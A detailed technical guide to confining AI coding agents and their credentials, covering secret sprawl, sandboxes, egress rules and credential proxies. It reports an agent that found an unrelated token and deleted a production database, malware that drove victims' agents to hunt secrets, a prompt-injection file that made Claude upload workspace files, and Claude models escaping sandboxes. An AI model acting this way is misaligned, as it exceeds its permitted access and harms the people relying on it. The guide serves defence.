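In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, analysed the stolen data. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of those secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who deletes one file may leave seven copies.

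The report's text gives the share of machines with more than ten secrets as about 30%, but GitGuardian's web version gives 44%, which matches the counts in its chart. These figures are only a rough guide to laptops, because 59% of the machines were CI runners.

Many secrets leak with no attacker involved. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked. Of those 2,117, 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which usually contain a username and password. This is partly because the setup instructions for some popular MCP servers put the key in a file that developers then commit. The count excludes private repositories, which are probably worse. GitGuardian found hardcoded secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of the public ones.

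Agents can also spread secrets by accident. Docker describes an agent that opens a `.env` file to find a key's name and then copies the real value into a test or a commit. GitGuardian reports that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate over 2025, but that by December the rate had fallen to that of human-only commits.

### Malware that used the victim's own agent

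In August 2025, an attacker compromised Nx, a set of build tools with about six million npm installs a week. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, the attacker exploited a flaw in a GitHub Actions workflow and stole the token that Nx used to publish its packages. Malicious versions then stayed on npm for four hours. When installed, they collected credentials, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to look for more, and uploaded the results to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

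The malware's use of AI agents worked badly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that about half the victims in its sample had a suitable agent installed. The malware started these agents with permission prompts turned off, but Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and the default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of Gemini CLI's runs. The agents took data in fewer than a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files taken contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

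Ordinary scanning therefore caused most of the losses, and a machine without a coding agent would have lost nearly as much. Removing a key also keeps newer agents from finding it, even if they search better.

Many victims were slow to revoke their leaked credentials. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. Attackers used stolen tokens to make private repositories public, at least 6,700 by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's, which exposed more secrets. The share of working tokens fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked them itself.

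### An agent that found a token and used it

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of its own company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. No attacker was involved. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane says the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

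To do that, the agent needed an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the database and the backups stored with it, in nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so it overstates the final loss, but his customers still spent a Saturday handing over cars without booking records.

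Crane gives a lot of weight to a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model will write such a text on request, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted that way. The confession does confirm that the agent had been given a rule against running irreversible Git commands nobody had asked for. Railway's API checked only the token, not whether the agent was following that rule.

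### Delete first, then narrow

Deleting credentials is the easiest and most complete way to reduce the credentials an agent can use. The developer should delete a key at the service that issued it, because that disables all eight copies at once. The back-end developer described earlier can check when her old migration key was last used, disable it for two weeks, and delete it if nothing breaks.

If a key has to stay, the next step is to reduce what it can do. A token that can publish only one package is safer than one that can publish every package the company owns, and many jobs need only read access.

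PocketOS also shows the limits of narrowing a token's scope. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that the one involved covered the whole account. A project token for staging would have protected production, but none of the token types Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single kind of operation, such as changing domains. If Crane had needed to change production domains, even the narrowest token might have been able to delete the production volume. Administrators should check what a token permits rather than rely on its intended purpose.

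### One repository for one hour

A rough measure of the exposure from a stolen GitHub token is the number of repositories it covers multiplied by the hours it keeps working after the theft. If the company takes 30 days to notice the theft and revoke the token, it could work for up to 720 hours.

| Stolen token | Repositories | Hours | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, 40 repositories | 40 | 720 | 28,800 |
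| Permanent, one repository | 1 | 720 | 720 |
| One hour, 40 repositories | 40 | 1 at most | 40 |
| One hour, one repository | 1 | 1 at most | 1 |

A leaked token may keep working for longer than thirty days. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Over four years, the permanent token for 40 repositories would give about 1.4 million repository-hours of access.

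A thief can do a lot in the first hour, so a narrow scope matters more, relative to a short lifetime, than the table suggests. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) reports that in Nx's second compromise, in May 2026, malware in a dependency took a contributor's `gh` token and used it on GitHub within 74 seconds. A one-hour limit wouldn't have prevented that, but it would have made the token useless when the attacker came back with it four days later. A narrower scope would have helped from the first minute, because the attacker tampered with workflows in several repositories.

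Short-lived tokens also give little protection if the agent can renew them. Many programs keep a refresh token, which they can use to get new ones without another login. In an interview in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls this "a long-lived secret by another name". He suggests tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere.

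A company can use a GitHub App, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person, to get one-hour tokens limited to chosen repositories. The App's private key doesn't expire on its own, so it must be kept where the agent can't read it, such as in a credential proxy.

### A separate identity for the agent

If an agent uses the developer's login, GitHub's logs record everything the agent does as the developer's activity. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without locking the developer out.

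Thakker would give every agent its own identity. When the agent works for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both identities allow. For example, if a developer can change 40 repositories and the agent's identity covers six, five of which she can change, then the agent can change only those five when working for her. CyberScoop reports that May 2026 guidance from the Five Eyes governments also recommends a verified identity for each agent, along with short-lived credentials.

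Many services can't combine two identities like this. A separate account with access to a few repositories is a reasonable substitute, but its logs won't show who gave the agent the task unless the company records that elsewhere.

Giving an agent its own account doesn't restrict it if it can still use the developer's logins. The PocketOS agent searched for a token when it needed one, and an agent whose own account can't push to a repository might do the same with the developer's `gh` login. The developer's credentials have to be kept off the machine, under another operating system account, or outside a sandbox that blocks the agent from reading them.

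### A second approval for destructive operations

When a task does need a powerful credential, the service that carries out the operation can require approval from someone else. Before May 2026, any core contributor could release a new version of Nx Console, the editor extension that the attacker later published. According to Hsu, each release now needs approval from someone other than the person who started it.

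Thakker applies the same idea to infrastructure. The agent may propose a change and run the plan, but applying the change requires a separate permission and the company's normal review.

The approval has to come from outside the agent's session. An approval prompt in the agent may catch a dangerous shell command, but it can't catch a program that sends a request straight to the provider. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to the owner's phone. It makes sense to require this only for operations like deployments and deletions, to avoid approval fatigue.

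An undo period provides much of the same protection without requiring anyone's approval. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, and Railway added the same delay to its API after the incident. Backups should also require a different credential from the data they protect.

### What the reductions cost

Reducing credentials often breaks something at first. For example, an undocumented nightly report may depend on the old migration key. GitGuardian says leaked secrets stay valid for so long because teams have copied them into build systems, container images and other companies' tools, and replacing them might cause an outage.

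Short-lived tokens require more logins, and a long agent task can fail halfway when its token expires. Separate identities need owners and renewal dates. A company with 200 developers who each use two agents has 400 more accounts to manage if it creates an identity for each developer-agent pair. One identity per team is easier to manage, but makes it harder to trace an action to a person.

Developers will also skip an inconvenient control if nobody checks it. Nx developers were already supposed to run `gh` through 1Password, a password manager that supplies the token only when a command needs it. The contributor's machine wasn't set up that way, and Nx had no tool to detect this. Nx now forbids using `gh` directly on developers' machines. A password manager gives only partial protection, since the malware also took the contents of any open 1Password command-line session.

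Most companies should delete unused keys and narrow the permissions on the rest before adopting any new identity system. They can start both steps this week without adding a login.

### What to replace after an untrusted repository

A developer whose agent has run on a hostile repository should replace every credential the agent could access, because deleting local copies doesn't revoke any that an attacker may have.

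| Credential | What ends the access | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| `gh` login | Revoking the GitHub CLI app in GitHub's settings | Logging in again |
| Package and API tokens | Revoking them at the service | Removing them from the shell file |
| Cloud keys | Disabling the key and any temporary logins made with it | Deleting the credentials file |
| SSH keys | Removing the public key from GitHub and every server | Changing the passphrase |
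| Browser sessions | Signing out of all sessions at each service | Clearing the cookies |
| Keychain and password manager entries | Changing every entry that was readable at the time | Locking the store afterwards |
| The agent's own login | Revoking it at the vendor | Reinstalling the agent |

The first row follows Nx's August 2025 advisory, which GCVE's *Malicious code in @nx/js (npm)* (2025) reproduces. Hsu adds that tools such as `gcloud` and `op` could have issued or revealed further credentials during the exposure, so those credentials need replacing too.

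The developer should replace the credentials from another machine, because malware on the original one could steal the new ones too, starting with credentials that can publish software or create new accounts. Someone should then check the services' logs for keys, users or repositories that nobody recognises. In the second Nx compromise, the attacker deleted workflow records on the first day, and the evidence was in GitHub's audit log for a week before anyone looked. Hsu also recommends considering a full rebuild of the original machine, which is the only safe choice if the agent could reach the container engine's socket.

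Deciding what to do is harder when the repository was merely unfamiliar. Few developers will replace a dozen credentials every time they try a sample project. If they can't account for everything that ran, they should at least replace the keys that can publish packages or change production systems. If they had opened the project in a disposable virtual machine with a one-hour token for one repository, they would only need to revoke the token, delete the machine and check that repository for changes.

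## Confining the agent's process

Most developers need some credentials on their machines for work. A sandbox can prevent the agent from accessing those credentials and limit where the agent can send data.

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Normally the kernel checks only whether the user account has permission. A sandbox adds rules, so when an agent runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, the kernel can block the read even though the developer owns the file. The same rules apply to every process the agent's commands start, including build scripts and tests.

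A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access, as Anthropic explained when it announced Claude Code's sandbox. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any SSH key it can read. Network limits alone are not enough, because an agent with unrestricted file access could alter a file that later runs outside the sandbox and so regain network access.

### Six kinds of boundary

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, which applies a list of rules to a process and everything it starts. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome still relies on it. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, an account from February 2026, explain why Cursor chose it too. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too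 slowly and used too much memory.

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program in new namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as files or the network. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command's network namespace has no connection to the real network. A filter called seccomp can also block particular system calls. Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts file access.

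A container also uses namespaces, but it has its own set of files and tools, so the developer's home folder is absent unless somebody mounts it. The container's system calls still go to the host's kernel. gVisor puts a program between the container and the kernel that handles most of those calls itself. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a remote development machine moves the whole environment off the laptop.

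| Boundary | Shared with the host | What an escape needs | Start-up cost | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Kernel and every path the rules permit | A kernel flaw, a rule that is too broad, or an outside service that acts for the process | Very small | Docker, Git over SSH and some Go-based tools fail in Claude Code |
| Bubblewrap | Kernel and every path the rules permit | The same as for Seatbelt | Very small | Ubuntu 24.04 and later, and many containers, block it until someone changes their settings |
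| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | A kernel flaw, or a mounted folder or socket that gives access to the host | Starting the container | Linux programs only, and somebody has to maintain the image |
| gVisor | Mounted folders, and a small part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, then usually one in the kernel | Starting the container, then slower system calls | Programs that need a system call gVisor lacks |
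| Virtual machine | Hardware and mounted folders | A flaw in the virtualisation software | Under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, longer for a full desktop machine | Host services and security monitoring can't easily reach inside |
| Remote machine | Nothing on the laptop, unless the developer connects it | Access through a repository, network or login the machine can use | Setting up the machine, plus network delay | Local databases and devices are out of reach |

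Firecracker is software for small, fast virtual machines, and the start-up figure comes from Anthropic's guide to secure deployment.

Kernel flaws are probably not the main worry for most companies. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtualisation software Anthropic used were dependable, but the company's own network proxy failed. A careless exception, such as giving a container access to the host's Docker socket, can also undo a strong boundary.

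### What four agents allow by default

The table shows what shell commands can do in each agent's local sandbox, as the vendors documented it in 2026.

| | Claude Code 2.1.285 | Codex, default workspace mode | Cursor | Copilot CLI, preview from June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already on? | No | Yes | Not for every request | No |
| Read | Almost the whole disk | The whole disk | The whole disk in older documentation; `readBoundary` can narrow this | The repository and selected system and tool folders |
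| Write | Project, a temporary folder and added folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Current folder, Git metadata and some caches |
| Contact | Nothing until someone or something approves a host | Nothing | Nothing until settings permit it | The internet, but not the local network |
| Must an administrator deny credential folders? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless `readBoundary` excludes them | Mostly no, but tool folders can contain tokens |

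The Codex entry for reading follows from an example in OpenAI's *Permissions*. The example adds a rule denying access to the root folder to the standard workspace profile, which keeps Codex out of the rest of the disk. Cursor's read access is less clear. An older Cursor page says commands can read the filesystem, while a later one says they cannot freely read protected files, so administrators should test the installed version.

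In Claude Code's default sandbox, a test script on the back-end developer's laptop could read her cloud key and SSH key, and would inherit her `NPM_TOKEN`. Only the network rules would stop it from sending these credentials anywhere. According to GitHub, Copilot's defaults block most of the home folder but allow outbound internet access, so a script could upload the repository's source code.

Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so administrators have to choose what to block. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` stops sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files, except for a few paths the commands need. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (May 2026) shows another way, which is to deny reads of the home folder but make an exception for `.`, the current project. That exception works only in project settings, because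 in user settings `.` means `~/.claude` and the agent can no longer read the project.

File rules don't remove environment variables. The `sandbox.credentials` setting can remove the ones an administrator lists, but only from sandboxed commands. `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes credentials from every process Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not.

### Which parts run inside

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The rest of the program runs outside it, though people often assume that a sandbox confines the whole agent.

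| Part of a Claude Code session (2.1.285) | Inside the built-in sandbox? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands the model runs | Yes, unless someone has excluded them | Permission rules |
| The agent's own file and web tools | No | Permission rules |
| Local MCP servers | No | Only the developer's account permissions, once running |
| Command hooks | No | Only the developer's account permissions, once running |
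| Language servers and helper commands, such as one that fetches an API key | No | Only the developer's account permissions, once running |
| Commands the developer types after `!` | Usually no | Only the developer's account permissions |

Adding `~/.aws` to the sandbox's `denyRead` list stops the agent from reading files there with `cat`, but its Read tool can still open them. A permission rule that denies Read for the folder blocks both, because Claude Code also adds the path to the sandbox's rules. Neither rule affects a local MCP server, which can still read the folder.

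Coding agents differ in which tools and processes they confine. Codex's permission profiles cover local commands but not MCP servers. Copilot's sandbox initially covered shell commands, according to GitHub (2026), but managed settings can now require local MCP servers and language servers to run inside it. The Zed code editor limits only its agent's terminal and fetch tools.

Zed also warns that files an agent writes inside the sandbox may later run outside it. For example, the agent could add a macro to a Rust project, and the editor's language server would run it automatically with the developer's full access. Or the agent could change a `Makefile` that the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to some risky files, including `.mcp.json`, `.vscode`, shell startup files and Git hooks. It can't block changes to ordinary source code, because the agent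 has to edit that code to do its work. Developers need to review those changes before running the project outside the sandbox.

To confine everything, a company has to run the agent itself inside an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists containers, virtual machines and the sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to all of Claude Code. The runtime is a beta research preview. It also needs careful file rules, because Claude Code has to write to `~/.claude`, which contains some of its configuration. Unless the rules block writes to the sensitive files there, a compromised session could save a hook that runs outside the sandbox next time.

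Confining local MCP servers along with the agent can also cause problems. Anthropic originally ran them inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, then moved them out. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, updates broke their dependencies, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Cowork now treats local servers like other software that a user installs, and relies on administrators to decide which ones to enable. A company whose local servers run outside the virtual machine depends heavily on its MCP allowlist.

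### Egress rules and their gaps

In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine. When `npm` needs a package, it requests a connection to `registry.npmjs.org` through the proxy. The proxy checks that hostname against its list and either opens an encrypted connection or refuses. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect the traffic.

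A hostname doesn't identify who receives the data. The company's repositories share `github.com` with those of outsiders, and an attacker can open an account there. A rule that allows the domain so developers can download code therefore also permits uploads to people outside the company.

The egress rules for Anthropic's Cowork had to allow `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without it. An outside party reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed every request because each one went to an approved host.

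Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy that inspects requests to its API and rejects any without the virtual machine's own session token. Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as permission to use every function available there.

A program can also sometimes bypass a hostname check, because the proxy relies on the name the program gives it and the encrypted request can hide a different destination. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect this. It can also allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads, or accept requests only for the company's own account.

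Decryption takes work to run because programs in the sandbox have to trust a certificate authority that the company controls, and tools that ignore it will fail. Every password and token in the traffic is also readable at the proxy, so a break-in there would be serious. Claude Code has an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, that decrypts traffic to substitute credentials but doesn't filter content. A company that wants filtering has to supply its own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists then stop applying to that traffic, so the new proxy has to enforce them.

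For most companies, limiting the agent to a short list of hosts is a better first step than decrypting its traffic. The administrator should check who else could receive data at each host on the list. For example, an internal package mirror is safer than the public registry, where anyone with an account can receive an upload.

Several products have network settings that are easy to misread. In Codex, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted internet access unless the administrator also sets domain rules. With the older sandbox settings, those rules work only if the `network_proxy` feature is on, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. In Copilot on Windows, a program can bypass the host rules by connecting directly instead of through the proxy. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox blocks direct connections.

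An allowed hostname can also resolve to a local address, and the metadata address on cloud machines is a particular concern. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused allowed hostnames that resolve only to local addresses, including the metadata address. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the hostname resolved to. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI describes it as best-effort and recommends lower-level network controls where an attacker may control DNS.

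Most database drivers and plain `ssh` don't work through a proxy, so they fail in Claude Code's sandbox even if their destination is on the list. Developers usually get around this with `excludedCommands`, which runs a matching command outside the sandbox. The command then has no file or network limits, so an exclusion should name one specific command and never a general tool such as `docker *`.

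### When the sandbox can't start

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap or the platform isn't supported. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agent sandboxes do this silently inside containers, where the kernel features they need may be missing.

Codex fails closed when it can't enforce the selected policy on macOS, and it refuses policies that the Linux or Windows sandbox doesn't support. On an unsupported machine, Copilot's behaviour depends on how the policy was delivered. The command-line tool can decline a policy that came from GitHub's server and only sets `enabled`. If the policy came through device management or a file, sandboxed commands fail. Adding `failIfUnavailable` blocks both the model and its tools in either case.

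In Claude Code, these managed settings require the sandbox and keep its shell commands out of two credential folders:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.aws", "~/.ssh"] }
  }
}
```

`failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. `allowUnsandboxedCommands` lets the model retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to permission. A permission rule that already allows the command also approves the retry, so the developer may never see a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these retries. From version 2.1.285, doing so in managed settings also makes Claude Code ignore anything in a repository's settings that would loosen the sandbox.

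Developers can still loosen the confinement by adding exclusions to their own settings, and no managed lock prevents this. They can also permit reading one file inside a denied folder, because the rule for the narrower path takes precedence. `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` stops them from permitting such reads, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` stops them from permitting network hosts.

Under this policy, Claude Code won't start on native Windows, because its sandbox doesn't run there. Settings from Anthropic's console apply to everyone, so a company with Windows machines should use device management to deliver the policy only to Macs and Linux machines, and move Windows users to WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. Blocking `~/.ssh` can also break Git over SSH on Linux. In the macOS sandbox, Git over SSH fails even without the block.

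On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, bubblewrap may first need permission to create namespaces. Anthropic recommends a security profile that grants this permission only to bubblewrap. OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests a system setting that lifts the restriction for every program. Anthropic's method takes a little longer but is the better choice.

The other three products also let administrators set a minimum:

- In Codex, `allowed_permission_profiles` limits which profiles users can select, and anything missing from the list is unavailable. An administrator can leave out `:danger-full-access`, the profile with no sandbox. For its own staff, OpenAI uses an older setting that permits only the read-only and workspace modes.
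- Copilot needs `enabled`, `failIfUnavailable` and `allowBypass: false` together, because otherwise a user may be able to switch the sandbox off for a session. Adding `sandbox` to the policy cuts off older clients, including Copilot CLI before 1.0.93 and VS Code before 1.141.0. In VS Code, the restrictions apply only to Copilot sessions that use Agent Host.
- Cursor combines the extra readable and writable paths from all sources, so a repository can widen file access. An administrator's network allowlist replaces everyone else's, and an administrator can limit reading to the workspace for the whole team.

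### How many prompts a sandbox removes

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of those approvals were probably correct, since most commands are harmless, but Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks of the launch.

With the sandbox on, prompts fell by 84%. The remaining prompts would mostly concern commands that need something outside the sandbox. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures aren't comparable because the companies counted different things in different products. Neither company published its sample size.

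Cursor's developers also found that sandboxed agents at first kept repeating blocked commands without asking for more access. The agents recovered much better after Cursor added the reason for the failure to the command's result. By February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

These figures measure convenience, not how well a boundary withstands an attack or a model's attempts to escape. Anthropic mentions that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but gives no number. In an internal exercise in February 2026, with no such boundary in place, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that asked Claude to read the AWS credentials file and send its contents out. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the request, the safeguards that check user intent detected nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded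 that only file and network limits would have stopped the attack.

### Choosing a boundary

The agent's built-in sandbox is usually enough for everyday work in a company's own repositories, if an administrator requires it and blocks access to credential folders. It starts quickly and lets developers keep their usual tools. It is also the only option that Claude Code can enforce itself. A company that uses containers or virtual machines instead needs device management to stop people from running the agent outside them.

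An agent needs a boundary around its whole process when it runs unattended or works on an unfamiliar repository. Anthropic doesn't consider the built-in sandbox sufficient for fully unattended runs, because file tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside it. A container works if it doesn't mount the home folder or the Docker socket. A virtual machine is safer for code that might be hostile, because a flaw in the guest's kernel doesn't directly expose the host.

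Docker's sandboxes are a convenient version of this. Each one is a virtual machine with its own Docker engine, which avoids the conflict between Docker and Claude Code's sandbox. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker's sandboxes always block the host's network services and private address ranges. This protects internal systems, but an agent that needs the company's test database can't connect to it.

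Hosted environments suit teams that don't want to run virtual machines themselves. Codex cloud, for example, has a setup phase that can use the network and configured secrets. It then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless someone turns on internet access. Hosted environments are unsuitable for work that depends on a local service.

Security teams should also check how much of the agent's activity they can monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their endpoint monitoring didn't cover activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, which help with investigations but don't replace live monitoring.

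### A test with a fake credential

The quickest way to check a sandbox is to plant fake credentials and see whether the agent can read them. On a test account, the administrator creates a file called `~/.aws/sandbox-test` containing `FAKE-7391`, and sets `NPM_TOKEN` to `FAKE-7392` before starting the agent. Reading both values from an ordinary terminal first confirms that they are in place. Otherwise, a mistyped path could look like a successful block.

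| Ask the agent to do this | Result if the control works | Likely cause if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Run `cat ~/.aws/sandbox-test` | The command fails | Nobody has denied the folder |
| Open the same file with its file tool | The agent refuses access under a permission rule | The rule covers only shell commands |
| Run `printenv NPM_TOKEN` | No value appears | Nobody has listed the variable |
| Send `FAKE-7391` to a company test server that isn't on the allowlist | The connection fails and the server logs nothing | An earlier approval added the host, or network access is unrestricted |

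Two more checks don't involve the model. First, an administrator can add a test hook that tries to read the file, which shows whether hooks run inside the boundary. With Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the read will succeed because hooks run outside the sandbox. Second, on Linux, the administrator can remove bubblewrap and restart Claude Code, which should then refuse to start.

A test that the agent can't read a credential file passes only if the sandbox or a permission rule blocks the read. A refusal by the model doesn't count, because another prompt might get it to read the file. In Codex, `codex sandbox linux` and `codex sandbox macos` avoid this problem by running a command directly under the sandbox. In Claude Code, anything typed after `!` usually runs outside the sandbox, so the administrator has to ask the model to run each command, and should decline any offer to retry without the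 sandbox.

GitHub says that changes to Copilot's sandbox settings don't affect a session that is already running, so the agent needs a restart before each new test. If `FAKE-7391` does reach the test server, the administrator should find out which process sent it before changing any rules. If a shell command sent it, the likely fault is in the egress list, but if a hook or an MCP server sent it, the sandbox boundary is in the wrong place.

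## Supplying credentials through a proxy

An agent in a sandbox still has to call the model, fetch code from GitHub and query the company's services, and each of these requires a key or token. A credential proxy is a process outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to a request after the agent sends it. The agent can then use the credential without being able to read it.

### From placeholder to credential

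1. The sandbox contains a placeholder where the token would normally be, such as `GH_TOKEN=placeholder`. Many tools refuse to start if the variable is empty.
2. A tool puts the placeholder in an ordinary request and sends it.
3. The proxy checks the destination. Some proxies also check the method (`GET` reads, `DELETE` deletes) and the path, which is the part of the address after the hostname.
4. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential.
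5. The proxy forwards the request and returns the response. It can also log what happened. sproxy, a small proxy of this kind, records the host, the method and its decision for each request.

HTTPS makes this harder, because it encrypts everything between the tool and the server. The proxy must either receive the request before encryption or decrypt it on the way. To decrypt it, the proxy creates its own certificate for, say, `api.github.com` and signs it with a local certificate authority that the sandbox trusts. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub.

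### Three designs

The simplest design doesn't require the proxy to decrypt traffic. Many tools let users set the address of the service they call, known as the base URL. nono, a sandbox for agents, can point that setting at a proxy on the same machine and give the tool a session token instead of the real key. The proxy checks the token, replaces it with the key and encrypts the request before sending it on. Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` supports the same arrangement, but Anthropic notes that it covers only requests to the model. Git, npm and most other tools need a different method.

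Docker Sandboxes uses a proxy on the developer's machine to intercept HTTPS traffic. According to Docker's *Manage credentials* (December 2026), the proxy overwrites the request's login header with the credential for the destination. The credentials are normally stored in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain service, they are stored in a file that any unsandboxed process running as the developer can read.

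Docker also has an experimental option for secrets that don't fit its usual services. In August 2026, Docker's proxy replaced such a secret's placeholder with the real value anywhere in a request to an approved host. By December, it did so only in certain headers. The older behaviour was risky because the agent writes the request body. If the agent had put the placeholder in a public comment, the proxy would have published the real secret.

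The third design intercepts traffic at the network layer, so it doesn't depend on each tool's proxy settings. LangSmith, a LangChain platform that runs agents in hosted sandboxes, works this way. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, explains that not all languages and package managers reliably respect those settings. Node.js's built-in `fetch()`, for example, ignores them by default. NVIDIA's OpenShell, another agent sandbox, also enforces its rules outside the agent's process.

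| Design | Local certificate authority? | What breaks | Where the real secret is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base URL (nono) | No | Tools that can't change the service's address | With the proxy, outside the sandbox |
| HTTPS interception on the host (Docker Sandboxes) | Yes | Tools that reject the proxy's certificate | The host's keychain or a protected file |
| Network layer (LangSmith, OpenShell) | Yes, for HTTPS requests that need a credential | Tools that reject the certificate and, in LangSmith, anything that isn't TCP | LangSmith's workspace settings or OpenShell's gateway |

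Anyone who obtains a certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. nono 0.61.0, which can also intercept HTTPS, limits this risk by creating a new authority for each session and keeping its private key in memory. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a separate short-lived authority for each sandbox. If a tool rejects nono's certificate, nono drops the connection rather than letting it through uninspected.

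Pointing the agent's base URL at the proxy is enough for a company that only needs to hide the model key, but if the agent also uses GitHub and private packages, the proxy needs to intercept that traffic too.

### Masking in Claude Code

On the developer's own machine, Claude Code can give sandboxed shell commands a placeholder and substitute the real credential in their requests to the server. Anthropic calls this masking. As of October 2026, the substitution requires the experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting. Without that setting, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real credential doesn't leak.

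Each masked credential can have an `injectHosts` list of the hosts that may receive it. Without this list, the proxy sends the real value to every host on the domain allowlist, so an `NPM_TOKEN` intended for the package registry could reach an unrelated service.

The other default applies on Linux, where an administrator can mask just the secret part of a file by supplying a pattern that finds it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the whole file readable unless `onExtractNoMatch` is set to `deny`, which blocks the file. On macOS, Claude Code normally blocks masked files altogether, so tools that log in with them stop working inside the sandbox.

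A repository can't turn on masking or control where a credential goes, because Claude Code accepts these settings only from the user, the administrator or the command line.

### One request through OpenShell

Suppose an agent in an OpenShell sandbox has fixed a bug in `example/shop` and needs to comment on issue 17. It runs `gh`, which prepares this request:

```text
POST /repos/example/shop/issues/17/comments
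Host: api.github.com
Authorization: token PLACEHOLDER
```

The company has written two rules for this task. One permits reading the repository, and the other permits commenting on this issue:

```yaml
rules:
  - allow:
      method: GET
      path: /repos/example/shop/**
  - allow:
      method: POST
      path: /repos/example/shop/issues/17/comments
```

NVIDIA's *Providers* (September 2026) describes two separate checks. First, the proxy checks that the network policy allows `gh` to contact GitHub and has a rule covering this method and path. Second, the credential's own list of destinations must include port 443 at `api.github.com`. Both checks pass, so the proxy replaces `PLACEHOLDER` with the real token and sends the request to GitHub, which posts the comment.

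If the agent sends the placeholder to `uploads.example.com` instead, the proxy returns a 403 error, even if the network policy allows that host. It records the mismatch but not the secret. If the agent tries to delete the repository, the network policy blocks the request because no rule permits `DELETE`.

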